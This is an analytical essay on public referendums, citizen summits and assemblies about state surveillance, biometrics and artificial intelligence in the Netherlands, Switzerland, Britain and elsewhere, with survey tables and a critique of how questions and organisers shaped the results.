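This rule meant that a Yes vote could help the No side. Without the Yes voters, turnout would have been 27.6% instead of 51.5%, and the result would not have counted. Supporters of the act could in theory have invalidated the result by not voting, as opponents of proposals in Italy and Taiwan could. But about 90% of Yes voters would have had to stay home, because some 308,000 Yes votes were enough to raise turnout to 30%. Polls also showed their side well ahead, so they had little reason to try.

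A boycott would have been far easier if most municipalities had not held council elections on the same day. Turnout in the few that did not was 30.21%. If the whole country had voted at that rate, the referendum would have been invalid if fewer than one in fifty of the law's supporters had stayed home.

*Het Wiv-referendum* (Jacobs, van Klingeren and colleagues, 2018) analysed the vote using the LISS panel, a random sample of Dutch households that answers surveys online. It found that supporters had turned out slightly more often than opponents. About 12% of voters said they would not have come without the council elections. This group favoured the act by 55% to 34%, while the other voters opposed it by 50% to 46%. The council elections therefore slightly narrowed the No side's lead, though people are not very reliable about what they would have done.

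### "Dragnet law" and the fight against terrorism

Opponents called the act the *sleepwet*, or dragnet law, and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom said it failed to protect citizens' rights. The government said the services needed new powers against terrorists and cyberattacks. Intel Today's *One Year Ago — Dutch Expand the Powers of Intelligence Agencies* (2018) quotes Rob Bertholee, the head of the AIVD, as saying the law was "for the safety of the Netherlands".

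The two sides also disagreed about when surveillance causes harm. Supporters stressed that the services would quickly discard most of what they collected, so an innocent person would lose little. But berthub.eu's *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law*, a technical commentary, notes that under European case law merely intercepting and storing data infringes privacy and needs a justification. Someone who takes this view can object to a bulk tap even if nobody reads the messages.

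Harkema found that none of the opponents he studied denied that terrorism was a security problem. Some warned of another danger, such as the state's own power, and others attacked the legitimacy of the law or the people behind it. They could therefore oppose the law without arguing that the terrorist threat was small.

Five months before the vote, the polling firm I&O Research tested the effect of such arguments. For *Referendum ‘sleepwet’* (2017), it randomly divided 1,266 likely voters into three groups and gave each group a different text before asking how they would vote.

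| Text shown | For the act | Against | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only arguments for | 52% | 30% | 19% |
| Arguments for and against | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| Only arguments against | 41% | 42% | 17% |

Removing the arguments against the act from the balanced text made almost no difference, while removing the arguments for it eliminated a 20-point lead. Many people probably already knew the argument about terrorism. The texts also differed in strength, because the one against the act compared it to a government permanently installing a camera and microphone in your home, and the balanced one left this comparison out. The experiment therefore shows the effect of which arguments people read and how forceful they were. It doesn't show the effect of the nickname alone, because I&O's own question called the act the "tapping law" in every group.

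The real campaign may have resembled the third text. The governing parties were conspicuously quiet, and many had planned no separate campaign. In the LISS survey, 31% of respondents said they had often come across information about the act's opponents in the week before the vote, compared with 21% for its supporters.

Wording may also explain part of an earlier drop in support. In September 2017, I&O asked people whether they were for or against "wider powers" for the services, as well as how they would vote, and 60% favoured the act. In early October, without that phrase, 50% did. But Lubach had broadcast his appeal between the two polls, so the effects of the wording and the publicity can't be separated.

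### What Dutch voters knew

Nine days before the vote, I&O Research finished a larger survey of 4,413 people, reported in *Specific parts of Wiv still unknown* (2018). Sixty-eight percent said they had come across the law and were reasonably well informed about it, up from 55% in early February. They did less well when interviewers tested them on its contents.

| Share who believed this | Everyone | Planned to vote Yes | Planned to vote No |
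|---|---|---|---|
| The services may intercept more cable data, including that of innocent people | 60% | 65% | 79% |
| They may keep the data for up to three years | 67% | 78% | 73% |
| They may hack a suspect through a third party | 38% | 43% | 52% |
| They may share unexamined data with foreign agencies | 31% | 36% | 44% |
| They may arrest suspects (false) | not reported | 47% | 34% |

Opponents knew more about most of the powers that worried critics, while supporters were more likely to know about the new review commission. Each side knew more about the parts that suited its argument. None of these questions measured how well people understood the risks, such as how often bulk interception stops an attack or how often officials misuse the data.

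Most respondents accepted that the services could share information with foreign agencies, but a majority objected when interviewers added that the services would share it without reading it first. This is more than a wording effect, because the added detail was a real feature of the act that most people did not know about.

The same survey put the act ahead by 51% to 30%, with 19% undecided. If every undecided person had voted No, the No side would have received 49%, about what it got. Either nearly all of them voted No, or some supporters changed their minds late, or the sample contained too many supporters.

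The LISS panel could have helped to settle this. Researchers questioned its members in February, just before the vote and again afterwards. Jacobs's *Second measurement* (2019) documents that the second round asked people how they would vote and why. However, Jacobs and colleagues used only the last round in their report, so it shows the voters' reasons but not how the campaign changed them.

Of those who voted Yes, 58% said they wanted to protect the country's safety and 14% said they had nothing to hide. Those who voted No gave more varied reasons, including privacy (39%), flaws in the act (12%), fear that data would end up abroad (10%) and distrust of politics (7%). Yet 47% of No voters agreed that the AIVD needed more powers, and only 12% thought the act contained enough safeguards. Many therefore wanted a better version of the law, as some Swiss voters wanted a slower exit from nuclear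 power.

Jacobs and colleagues also report that 40% found the information about the act unreliable and only 13% found it reliable. These figures are doubtful because the average answer was 3.28 on a scale where 5 meant full agreement that the information was reliable, so more people should have agreed than disagreed. Either the two percentages or the ends of the scale were probably swapped.

### What the government changed, and what it abolished

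Months before the vote, Sybrand Buma, the leader of the governing Christian Democrats, said that the government would ignore the result. The television programme EenVandaag surveyed its opinion panel and reported in *Rapportage Buma en de Aftapwet* that 75% disapproved of his remark, including 53% of his party's voters. The remark may also have discouraged some people from voting. Among non-voters in the LISS survey, 19% said that the referendum would change nothing, compared with 10% at the previous referendum, on a treaty with Ukraine.

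The government responded in a letter of 6 April, mentioned in the *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2018) of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate. It kept the act and added several guarantees, described in PRP Channel's *Holland*. The services would make bulk interception "as targeted as possible" and hardly ever use cable interception on purely domestic traffic. They would keep unexamined data for one year instead of three, though a minister could extend this. They would also assess a foreign agency's human rights record and oversight before sharing data with it.

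Opponents in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, objected that extensions could still add up to three years and that the text of the act had not changed. The act took effect on 1 May 2018, and parliament wrote some of the promises into it in 2021. This was a partial success for the many No voters who had wanted changes, but not for those who had wanted to stop bulk interception.

The coalition had agreed to abolish the advisory referendum before this vote, and the law allowing such votes ended on 10 July 2018, three years after it began. According to Jacobs and colleagues, no other democracy had ever introduced such a right and then abolished it. The government argued in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, that the referendum had not delivered what people expected, partly because many voters assumed that a valid No would stop a law. That is a fair criticism of advisory votes, but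 making the referendum binding would also have solved the problem. Dutch researchers still study support for a binding referendum, as in Montesquieu Instituut's *Policy Paper correctief bindend referendum* (2026).

### How the Dutch services used the cable

In its first three years, the new power produced neither the dragnet that opponents feared nor much of the intelligence that the government had promised. CTIVD's *Summary of review report about the use of cable interception* (2022) covers May 2018 to March 2021. The services wanted to intercept every available channel on certain cable routes, but the new commission refused because it considered this disproportionate and not "as targeted as possible", a standard that the government had promised after the vote.

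The commission then allowed only exploratory "snapshots". The services could record a channel for at most two hours a day, and designated technicians would check whether it was worth intercepting properly. The CTIVD found that the services had destroyed the data promptly and shared none of it with foreign agencies. One in ten No voters had feared such sharing. But the services had also used some powers without authorisation and broken a rule that kept the data away from the intelligence teams. The heads of both services had put operations ahead of their legal duty to process data properly.

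The safeguards created extra privacy work that took staff away from investigations, a drawback that few people discussed during the campaign. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Operational effectiveness of the AIVD and MIVD under pressure* (2021) found that the government and parliament had thought too little about how the services would carry out the act.

The CTIVD also found that the official explanation of cable interception did not match technical practice. Data takes the cheapest or fastest route, so nobody can fully predict where a message will travel, but politicians had presented the services as able to identify in advance exactly which channels carried the relevant messages. The CTIVD called cable interception a bulk power by definition and said most of the data would always concern people the services were not investigating.

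The official voter information had been more careful than the politicians. It warned that the services could end up with data about people with no bad intentions. But it also said that the services could not intercept communications "completely untargeted" and would filter out irrelevant traffic such as Netflix. The CTIVD questioned whether streaming traffic was always irrelevant. Voters could have read an accurate summary of the legal limits and still misjudged how much data the services would collect. The nickname "dragnet" described the scale of collection more accurately than the ministers' assurances did, but it left out the limits on what happened to the data afterwards.

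Since July 2024, a temporary Dutch law has provided a separate legal basis for exploratory interception in investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. Citizens could not demand a referendum on the law because the right to do so no longer existed.

### Switzerland 2016: the booklet and the cable

In 1989 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry discovered that the federal police had kept secret files on about 900,000 people. Even so, in June 1998 about three quarters of voters rejected an initiative to abolish the political police, the same day they voted on the gene protection initiative.

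The Swiss Intelligence Service Act of 2015 let the federal intelligence service tap phones, bug private rooms and hack computers with the approval of a court and the defence minister. It also let the service search cross-border cable traffic for specified terms. Left-wing parties and civil-rights groups collected enough signatures to force a referendum. Between parliament's approval and the vote on 25 September 2016, terrorists attacked Paris, Brussels and Nice. The act passed with 65.5% of the vote and a majority in every canton. The attacks probably increased support for it, but they were also evidence about the risk, as reactor accidents are.

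The Swiss government told voters that it expected to use the most intrusive measures in about ten cases a year, and that the act would not bring blanket surveillance. It described cable interception as a way to gather information about events abroad. The intelligence service could not use a message if the sender and recipient were both in Switzerland. The official booklet sent to every voter reflected this position.

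The rule limits what the service may use, but someone must first capture and search the traffic to find out whom it concerns. A message between two people in Zurich may also pass through a server abroad. In January 2024 the online magazine Republik reported that the searches covered communications of people in Switzerland on a large scale. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court, ruling on a complaint from the civil-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft and several individuals, held that the system violated the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Among other faults, the system gave too little protection to journalists' sources and to lawyers' communications with clients, and those affected had no effective way to challenge the surveillance afterwards. The court gave parliament five years to correct the law.

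The booklet had therefore described the legal limits but given voters little idea of how many people the searches would affect. Courts can annul a Swiss vote if official information is seriously wrong. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled a national vote for the first time, because the government had told voters in February 2016 that a tax penalty affected 80,000 working married couples, when the true figure was about 454,000. It is much harder to correct a description of a secret programme before polling day than a wrong number like this.

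### Data retention: decided mostly by judges

In March 2016 the Swiss parliament also revised the law on telecommunications surveillance. The law requires phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications, such as who called whom, when and from where, for six months. This data retention covers everyone, not only suspects. Parliament dropped a plan to extend the period to twelve months. Opponents, led by youth parties and the Pirate Party, tried to force a referendum but did not hand in 50,000 valid signatures by the July deadline.

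The Swiss therefore voted on the intelligence act but not on a law that affected nearly every phone user. The failed signature drive does not show that people approved of data retention, because its outcome depended on the organisers' money and volunteers as well as on public opinion. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the six-month retention rule in 2018.

Judges have also decided most disputes about data retention elsewhere in Europe. A 2006 EU directive required companies to keep such records for six months to two years. Germany's constitutional court struck down the German version in 2010, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, and a Dutch court suspended the Dutch law in 2015. The Court of Justice has since ruled that EU countries may not retain everybody's traffic and location records to fight ordinary crime, but may do so for a limited time if they face a serious threat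 to national security.

Judges could attach such conditions because they did not have to accept or reject a whole law. They could also demand reasons from governments. But they ruled on whether a measure was compatible with basic rights, and their rulings do not show how much privacy the public would give up for better policing.

### Police powers and electronic identity

On 13 June 2021, 56.6% of Swiss voters approved new powers for the federal police against people they considered potential terrorists. The police could order such people, from the age of 12 and without a conviction, to report regularly, avoid certain people or stay in the country. House arrest required a court's approval and applied from the age of 15. UN human rights experts and more than 60 Swiss law academics objected to the law's broad definition of terrorist activity. Only Basel-Stadt voted No. Voters also decided on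 two pesticide initiatives and the Covid-19 law that day, which helps explain the high turnout.

Three months earlier, however, the same electorate had rejected a law on electronic identity, which lets people prove who they are online, with 64.4% voting against it on 7 March 2021. The state would have confirmed people's identity, but private companies, such as a consortium of banks, insurers and state-owned firms, would have issued the electronic identity and run the system. Opponents argued that this was a task for the state, like issuing passports. They also pointed out that the companies would hold data about when and where people used their electronic identity.

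Three days after the vote, all the groups in parliament called for a state system. The new law changed the features that opponents had criticised. The state issues the identity for free, it is stored only on the user's phone, and its use is voluntary. Users can prove, for example, that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Opponents of the new version, including the Pirate Party and groups that had fought the pandemic rules, forced another vote, and on 28 September 2025 the law passed with 50.4%, a lead of about 21,000 votes.

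Support rose by almost 15 points after the government changed the design, which suggests that many people in 2021 had objected to the private companies rather than to electronic identity itself. But nearly half still voted No, although polls had pointed to a comfortable Yes. Many opponents in 2025 feared that the state would gain a tool for surveillance, or that a voluntary identity would become hard to refuse. The Covid-19 certificate, which people had needed to enter restaurants for several months in 2021 and 2022, had made the second outcome easier to imagine.

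## Citizen summits and juries on surveillance technology

Dutch and Swiss voters could only accept or reject a whole surveillance law. Mini-publics have let people study particular technologies and say under what conditions they would tolerate them. SurPRISE, an EU-funded research project, did this with about 1,800 people in nine countries in 2014. In 2020 the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of 50 people in Britain, considered facial recognition and similar tools.

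### Twelve summits in nine countries

A citizen summit is a one-day mini-public in which a large group talks at small tables and answers questions with electronic keypads. As in a deliberative poll, the organisers record individual opinions, but the tables also write joint recommendations. SurPRISE held twelve summits between January and March 2014. Surveillance was in the news because the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance of the internet the year before.

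Recruiters looked for variety rather than drawing names at random. According to *Acceptable Surveillance-Orientated Security Technologies* (Degli Esposti and Santiago Gómez, 2015), they approached people in Madrid's streets and shopping centres and offered each a €50 voucher. For the two Birmingham summits, a market research company also used its own contact list, and the voucher was worth £100. The percentages below therefore describe only the participants, not national opinion.

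Each country discussed two of three technologies. Smart cameras use software to compare what they film with a database, for instance to find a stolen car by its number plate. Smartphone location tracking shows where a phone's owner goes over time. Deep packet inspection (DPI) examines the content of internet traffic as well as the addresses it travels between.

Participants received a booklet of about 40 pages by post. On the day, they watched a seven-minute film on each technology, which the researchers had edited from interviews with people from industry, regulators, security bodies, campaign groups and universities. They then talked for 45 minutes and answered more questions. The facilitator showed the group's answers after each question, so people often knew the majority view before they answered the next one, which could have pushed some of them to conform.

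### What participants accepted

Degli Esposti, Pavone and Santiago-Gómez (2017), in *Aligning security and privacy*, give results for all three technologies.

| Share who agreed | Smart cameras | Location tracking | DPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It improves national security | 59% | 51% | 48% |
| It is intrusive | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| The intrusion is acceptable given the benefits | 48% | 49% | 35% |
| Laws ensure that nobody misuses it | 24% | 28% | 19% |

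Different countries discussed different technologies, which could explain some of the gaps. But the gap between cameras and DPI also appears where the same people judged both. In Birmingham, 77% called smart cameras an effective security tool and 57% said the same of DPI. In Madrid, the figures were 63% and 43%. Participants often said they expect to be seen in the street but regard their emails as private.

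Some of the approval of smart cameras may have been approval of ordinary ones. When people in Madrid praised cameras, they mostly meant traditional systems, and they were sceptical about adding software that decides what looks suspicious.

Overall, 46% supported DPI as a national security measure and 34% opposed it. Yet only 35% agreed that its intrusion was acceptable given the benefits, so at least one participant in ten supported DPI without agreeing with this. The two questions sound similar, and a politician could cite either result.

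Countries also differed widely. The next table uses figures from SurPRISE's *Final publishable summary report*.

| Country | Technologies discussed | Call their country safe | Worry that surveillance technology is eroding privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Cameras, DPI | 81% | 80% |
| Denmark | Cameras, tracking | 92% | 68% |
| Germany | Cameras, tracking | 73% | 79% |
| Hungary | Cameras, tracking | 31% | 38% |
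| Italy | Tracking, DPI | 43% | 72% |
| Norway | Tracking, DPI | 90% | 78% |
| Spain | Cameras, DPI | 49% | 91% |
| Switzerland | Tracking, DPI | 84% | 78% |
| United Kingdom | Cameras, DPI | 57% | 65% |

Feeling less safe did not always go with worrying less about privacy. Hungarians felt the least safe and worried the least, but only half of the Spanish participants felt safe, and the Spanish worried the most. The project also found that people who felt more threatened were no more willing to accept the technologies, except for those who worried about their safety online.

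*Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti, 2025) reports that the share of British participants concerned about their own privacy rose from 35% to 69% during the day, and the share concerned about privacy in general rose from 46% to 65%. About 30% said they had become more negative about the technologies and 15% more positive. Even so, 90% believed at the end that such technologies help national security. There was no comparison group, and the first vote came after the booklet had gone out, so these figures don't include any effect the booklet had.

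### Do people trade privacy for security?

Governments often defend surveillance by saying that people must give up some privacy to be safer. Asking people how much privacy they would give up assumes this trade-off. In *Beyond the security paradox*, Pavone, Ball and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier studies for building it into their questions. The SurPRISE researchers set out to challenge the trade-off, so they were hardly neutral about the result.

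The researchers asked participants how effective and how intrusive each technology was, and whether they supported it. The more uncomfortable people felt about DPI, the less effective they thought it was (a correlation of −0.28). We might expect the opposite if people thought security required intrusion. Degli Esposti, Pavone and Santiago-Gómez suggest that participants expected surveillance of particular suspects to work better than surveillance of everyone. It's also possible that people who dislike a technology rate everything about it badly, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

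The project also checked whether people were more likely to accept a technology they considered both effective and intrusive. This was true only for DPI. Dibb and colleagues conclude that citizens did not trade privacy for security.

That seems too strong. Support for each technology rose with its perceived effectiveness and fell with its perceived intrusiveness, as one would expect if people weigh a benefit against a cost. Since 71% called DPI intrusive and 46% supported it, at least 17% must have supported something they found intrusive, assuming roughly the same people answered both questions. The results do count against the cruder view that people consider only these two things and think more of one always means less of the other.

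Of all participants, 59% wanted governments to use the technologies routinely for national security and 69% wanted governments to give priority to alternatives that need no surveillance, so at least 28% wanted both. A survey that offered only a choice between more surveillance and less security would have counted these people as supporters of surveillance and missed their preference for the alternatives.

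### Trust and effectiveness

The researchers mainly emphasize trust in the agencies that use the technologies. Their regression for DPI, based on 864 participants, estimates how much support changes with each opinion when the others are held constant. All answers were on a five-point scale.

| One point more agreement that | Change in support for DPI |
|---|---|
| DPI is an effective national security tool | +0.47 |
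| The agencies using it are trustworthy | +0.31 |
| It does not bother me if it targets only criminals | +0.15 |
| It is forced on me without my permission | −0.13 |
| It could lead to someone misinterpreting my behaviour | −0.08 |

Trust was the second most important factor in support for DPI, after the belief that it works. But trust may also affect support indirectly, by making people more willing to believe that an agency's tools work.

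*What's in it for us?* (Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb, 2021) used data from all nine countries and divided trust into three parts. Benevolence, the belief that agencies care about citizens' welfare, predicted support for all three technologies among both critics and supporters. Integrity, the belief that agencies do not abuse their power, mattered only to critics of location tracking and DPI. The belief that a technology improves security still strongly predicted support for all three technologies.

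People did not have to trust the agencies using a technology to approve of it. In Birmingham, 68% thought the intrusion from smart cameras was justified, although only 31% thought the agencies using them were competent and only 16% thought those agencies did not abuse their power. Acceptance may also affect trust, because according to SurPRISE, agencies that use a more acceptable technology also seem more trustworthy.

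Participants mostly recommended ways to control surveillance. Pavone and colleagues found ten criteria that came up in every country, including clear international law, limits on what agencies collect, a right to see and delete one's own data, and keeping private companies out of security work. Some participants wanted agencies to notify everyone they had watched, even if that put an operation at risk. The EU adopted new data protection laws in 2016 that match several of these criteria, but legislators began work on them before the summits, so the summits deserve little credit for the laws.

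### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

Biometric technologies identify or classify people by their bodies or behaviour, for instance by face, voice or fingerprint. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked a council of 50 demographically diverse people, "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?" The members heard evidence and discussed it in 60 hours of workshops, in person and online, between February and October 2020, according to the institute's *Listening to the public* (2023).

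The Council's report of March 2021 asked for stronger laws on biometrics, an independent body to oversee their use, and minimum standards for designing and deploying them, but not for a general ban. Biometric Update's *It's all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance* reports that members thought neither government nor industry had shown it could be trusted with such tools. The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, and it chose the organisers and the question, which is a reason for some caution, though the question's wording, "is or isn't OK", is fairly neutral.

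Survey results also depended on the question. In the institute's earlier national survey, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use of facial recognition, and 46% wanted a right to opt out, rising to 56% among people from ethnic minorities, according to the website Interface. In a later survey by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), 63% were comfortable with police using it. Comfort was highest for finding missing people, at 78%. A person could hold both views, for example by welcoming police use of the tool to find a lost child while wanting a law that limits it.

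The institute also commissioned a legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder, who found the existing law fragmented and unclear. His recommendations included a new act of parliament and a regulator that would publish a register of public-sector uses, according to Biometric Update's *Ryder review calls for biometrics regulation through new comprehensive legislation*.

In November 2022, 30 Council members met again to assess the ICO's plans for guidance on biometric data. Biometric Update's *UK citizens biometrics council says ICO guidance is a step* reports that they saw significant progress but doubted that the regulator could enforce its rules, and that they suggested new laws. The ICO published its guidance in February 2024.

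Guidance explains existing law and can't create the new law the Council wanted. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that in May 2025 Britain still had a patchwork of rules, and that the institute argued some police uses of live facial recognition might be unlawful. In December 2025, almost five years after the Council's report, the government began a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition. Police forces had already been using the technology for years, so the Council had not delayed it.

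### Judging tools whose results are secret

SurPRISE participants gave opinions on whether DPI works without seeing evidence of how often it does. Some noticed this, and one British table asked the government for statistics on how DPI "has benefited us" and how many interceptions had taken place. A booklet could not supply these figures because intelligence agencies seldom publish them, partly to avoid revealing their methods. Even the agencies may not know how many attacks they have prevented, since they can't observe what would have happened without the technology.

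A single label such as "effective" also hides a system's error rates. Suppose a system scans the messages of 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. It flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are planning anything. Given these facts, one participant could call the system effective because it finds most of the attackers, and another could call it useless because investigators would have to check 10,000 innocent people. In Madrid 72% of participants worried that smart cameras could misinterpret their behaviour, and whether that fear was exaggerated depends on error rates that nobody gave them.

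The risk of misuse is just as hard to estimate. People learned of the surveillance Snowden exposed only because he leaked it, and no one knows how many abuses remain secret. Distrust may therefore be a sensible response to missing evidence, as it was for the South Australian jurors who doubted the government's forecasts. But it can't show how large the risk is.

The summits offer one weak check on consistency. British and Austrian participants read the same booklet and watched the same film on DPI, each in their own language, yet 58% of the British called it effective, compared with 28% of the Austrians. Neither group had data on its agencies' results, so the gap probably came mostly from what people already thought of their government or of surveillance. Still, the agencies may differ in skill and resources, so both groups could be right about their own country.

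Facial recognition is easier to check because testers can run it on photographs of known people and measure how often it errs, including its higher error rates for some ethnic minorities. But the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that accuracy alone would not make biometrics safe, because police could use a perfectly accurate system to watch one community more than others. Judging that risk requires records of where police use the technology and whom they stop.

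Neither project measured calibration, because SurPRISE asked only how strongly people agreed with a statement, and the Council asked what is acceptable. A future panel could estimate, for example, how many of every 1,000 people a system flags will turn out to be real suspects. A review body with access to the secret files, such as the Dutch committee that examined cable interception, could later publish the true figure without naming any target.

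## Assemblies and votes on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies have asked mini-publics about artificial intelligence. No country seems to have held a national vote on it. The closest equivalent is a set of local votes on data centres in the United States in November 2026. The table lists thirteen exercises with selected participants. It leaves out consultations that, like GM Nation?, were open to anyone. One of these, the French *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, drew 33,922 people in 2025.

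| Exercise | Organisers | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking, June 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI | About 1,000 Americans | Which AI risks matter most |
| Chatbot forum, Oct 2023 | Meta and Stanford | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should behave |
| People's Panel on AI, Nov 2023 | Connected by Data | 11 in Britain | AI and society |
| Citizens' panel, Feb–April 2024 | Belgian government | 60 | AI in the EU |
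| Deliberative poll, 2024 | Taiwan's digital ministry and Stanford | Over 450 | False information online |
| Generative AI forum, 2024 | Meta and Stanford | About 900 in five countries | How AI assistants should deal with users |
| Deliberative poll, Oct 2025 | Stanford | 254 Americans | Colorado's AI law |
| Citizens' assembly, Nov 2025 | EPFL and the University of Geneva | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general |
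| AI agents forum, Nov 2025 | Stanford, Meta and five other firms | 503 in the US and India | What AI agents should do |
| AI wearables forum | Meta and Stanford | 550 in the US and India | Privacy and user controls |
| AI Risk Inquiry, published Feb 2026 | Project Save the World | Not stated | Risks of AI |
| Data and AI Exchange, March 2026 | University of Edinburgh | 99 | Infrastructure, services, governance |
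| National Citizens' Assembly on AI, 2026 | Odyssean Institute | Not stated | AI, including catastrophic risk |

Five of the thirteen dealt with jobs, education or services: the British, Belgian and Swiss bodies, the poll on Colorado's law and the Edinburgh event. Another five dealt with how AI products should behave or with false information online, and one asked people to rank AI risks. Only the AI Risk Inquiry and the Odyssean Institute's assembly set out to discuss catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as from an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Only the AI Risk Inquiry is known to have discussed holding back AI development.

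As far as the organisers' accounts show, nobody had to act on the results. The report summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes that international bodies that deal with AI create "docking points", where they would have to hear such panels' recommendations.

### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

The AI Center of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in mini-publics, designed and moderated it. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of them at random, adjusting the odds so that the group would match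 the population in age, sex, education and political position.

The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The adjusted draw overcorrected for education: 37.5% of the members had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents. It couldn't correct for the nine in ten people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some of them from replying.

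The assembly met on two weekends. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and Swiss independence from foreign technology. The next day, after more talks, the assembly members sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend they cut these to five issues, set objectives for each and wrote proposals, half of them for politicians and half for society at large. The organisers count 20 proposals, though their English translation lists only 19.

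The members proposed a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person.

Since the members came from the people who had answered the survey, its results can be set beside their proposals.

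| Possible problem with AI | Very or extremely concerned | Related proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious use | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and false information | 77% | A label for human work |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection, a law on good practice |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
| Job losses | 59% | Four, including retraining and the tax |
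| Biased decisions | 50% | The audit body |

More respondents worried about uncontrollable AI than about jobs. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% also chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. Yet the members devoted a whole issue to jobs and made no proposal on control. They called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own only in the preamble, and in general terms.

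The members chose the issues themselves, and they may have thought that a Swiss office could do little about models built in California. The choice of speakers probably mattered too. Going by the report's list of topics, no speaker covered loss of control. Everyone has some experience of work and school, but people who worry about a danger will find it hard to write a proposal if they have heard no options for dealing with it.

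The proposal on research funding is open to a different objection, that the host may have influenced it. It recommends lasting public funding for AI research and lists EPFL first among its examples, along with Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build. The members had just spent four days at EPFL, with an EPFL professor as their main expert. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57% of the survey respondents had already said they trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% who trusted technology companies. The members might therefore have wanted to fund EPFL anyway, but the proposal would have been more convincing if another institution had hosted them.

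No authority had promised to respond. The organisers call the results a "working basis" for academic and political debate, and Salathé hopes to repeat the process in the whole country.

### Who set the agenda

The Belgian government called a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU, drawing 60 members by lot from the 1,170 people who replied, out of 16,200 letters sent. It asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers kept the agenda open. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian presidency explains that they gave no opening lecture on the challenges of AI, because that would have set a frame for the discussion.

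They also left out how the technology works because, they said, the citizens' expertise was "social and human, not technological". This suits deciding which risks are acceptable, but it makes risks harder to estimate. The members did not fully accept the limit. They put their own questions to experts on the second day, and in their report they complained that citizens have little information about AI development.

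The panel's nine key messages mostly concern work, education, the environment, deepfakes and Europe's economic position. A few come closer to limits on the technology. The panel wanted people to remain responsible for decisions in war and Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules. It also called for global agreements on AI covering ethics, climate and social justice, and cited the treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines as examples. Nobody seems to have asked the members whether some models should not be built at all.

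Officials from the Belgian government and the European institutions responded to the panel at a ceremony on 25 May 2024, which is more of a response than most such bodies got. But negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act before the panel finished. Press Club reports that the Act did not sufficiently cover two of the members' main concerns, AI's effect on the environment and deepfakes.

In November 2023, governments met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the catastrophic misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, recruited eleven members of the public to a People's Panel on AI. The panel followed the AI Fringe, a programme of public events held alongside the summit, and wrote recommendations. These included an international body to govern AI, help for workers and a continuing national conversation. The panel was not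 part of the summit, and no government was obliged to respond to its recommendations.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about risk more directly. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that participants saw two statements at a time about "making AI safe for the public" and picked the more important one. They could also add their own concerns for others to vote on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was a "committed audience", meaning it promised to listen. The organisers hoped to influence which risks AI companies measure.

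Such a ranking mixes the same two judgements that a voter on nuclear power has to combine. Someone who puts online fraud above engineered viruses may think that fraud is much likelier, or may never have considered that AI could help to make a virus. The order of the statements doesn't show which explanation is right, or how much more the higher-ranked statement matters. Participants also voted without hearing experts or discussing the statements, so there are no votes from before and after those steps to compare.

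### Did people come to like AI more?

Several organisers measured opinion at the start and end, and in each case participants became more favourable to AI. In Belgium the panel answered the same questionnaire twice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
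| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The fall on employment is odd, because the same people wrote a report warning of rising unemployment, lower pay and a threat to many professions. They may have come to think that governments could prevent these harms. Trust in politics hardly changed, so the members had not simply become more positive about everything. On their first afternoon, however, they had watched demonstrations of fifteen AI applications, which would tend to show the tools' strengths. There was no comparison group, and the organisers reported no test of knowledge.

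The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards. The EPFL AI Center calls the shift statistically significant, but the main report does not give its size or include a knowledge test.

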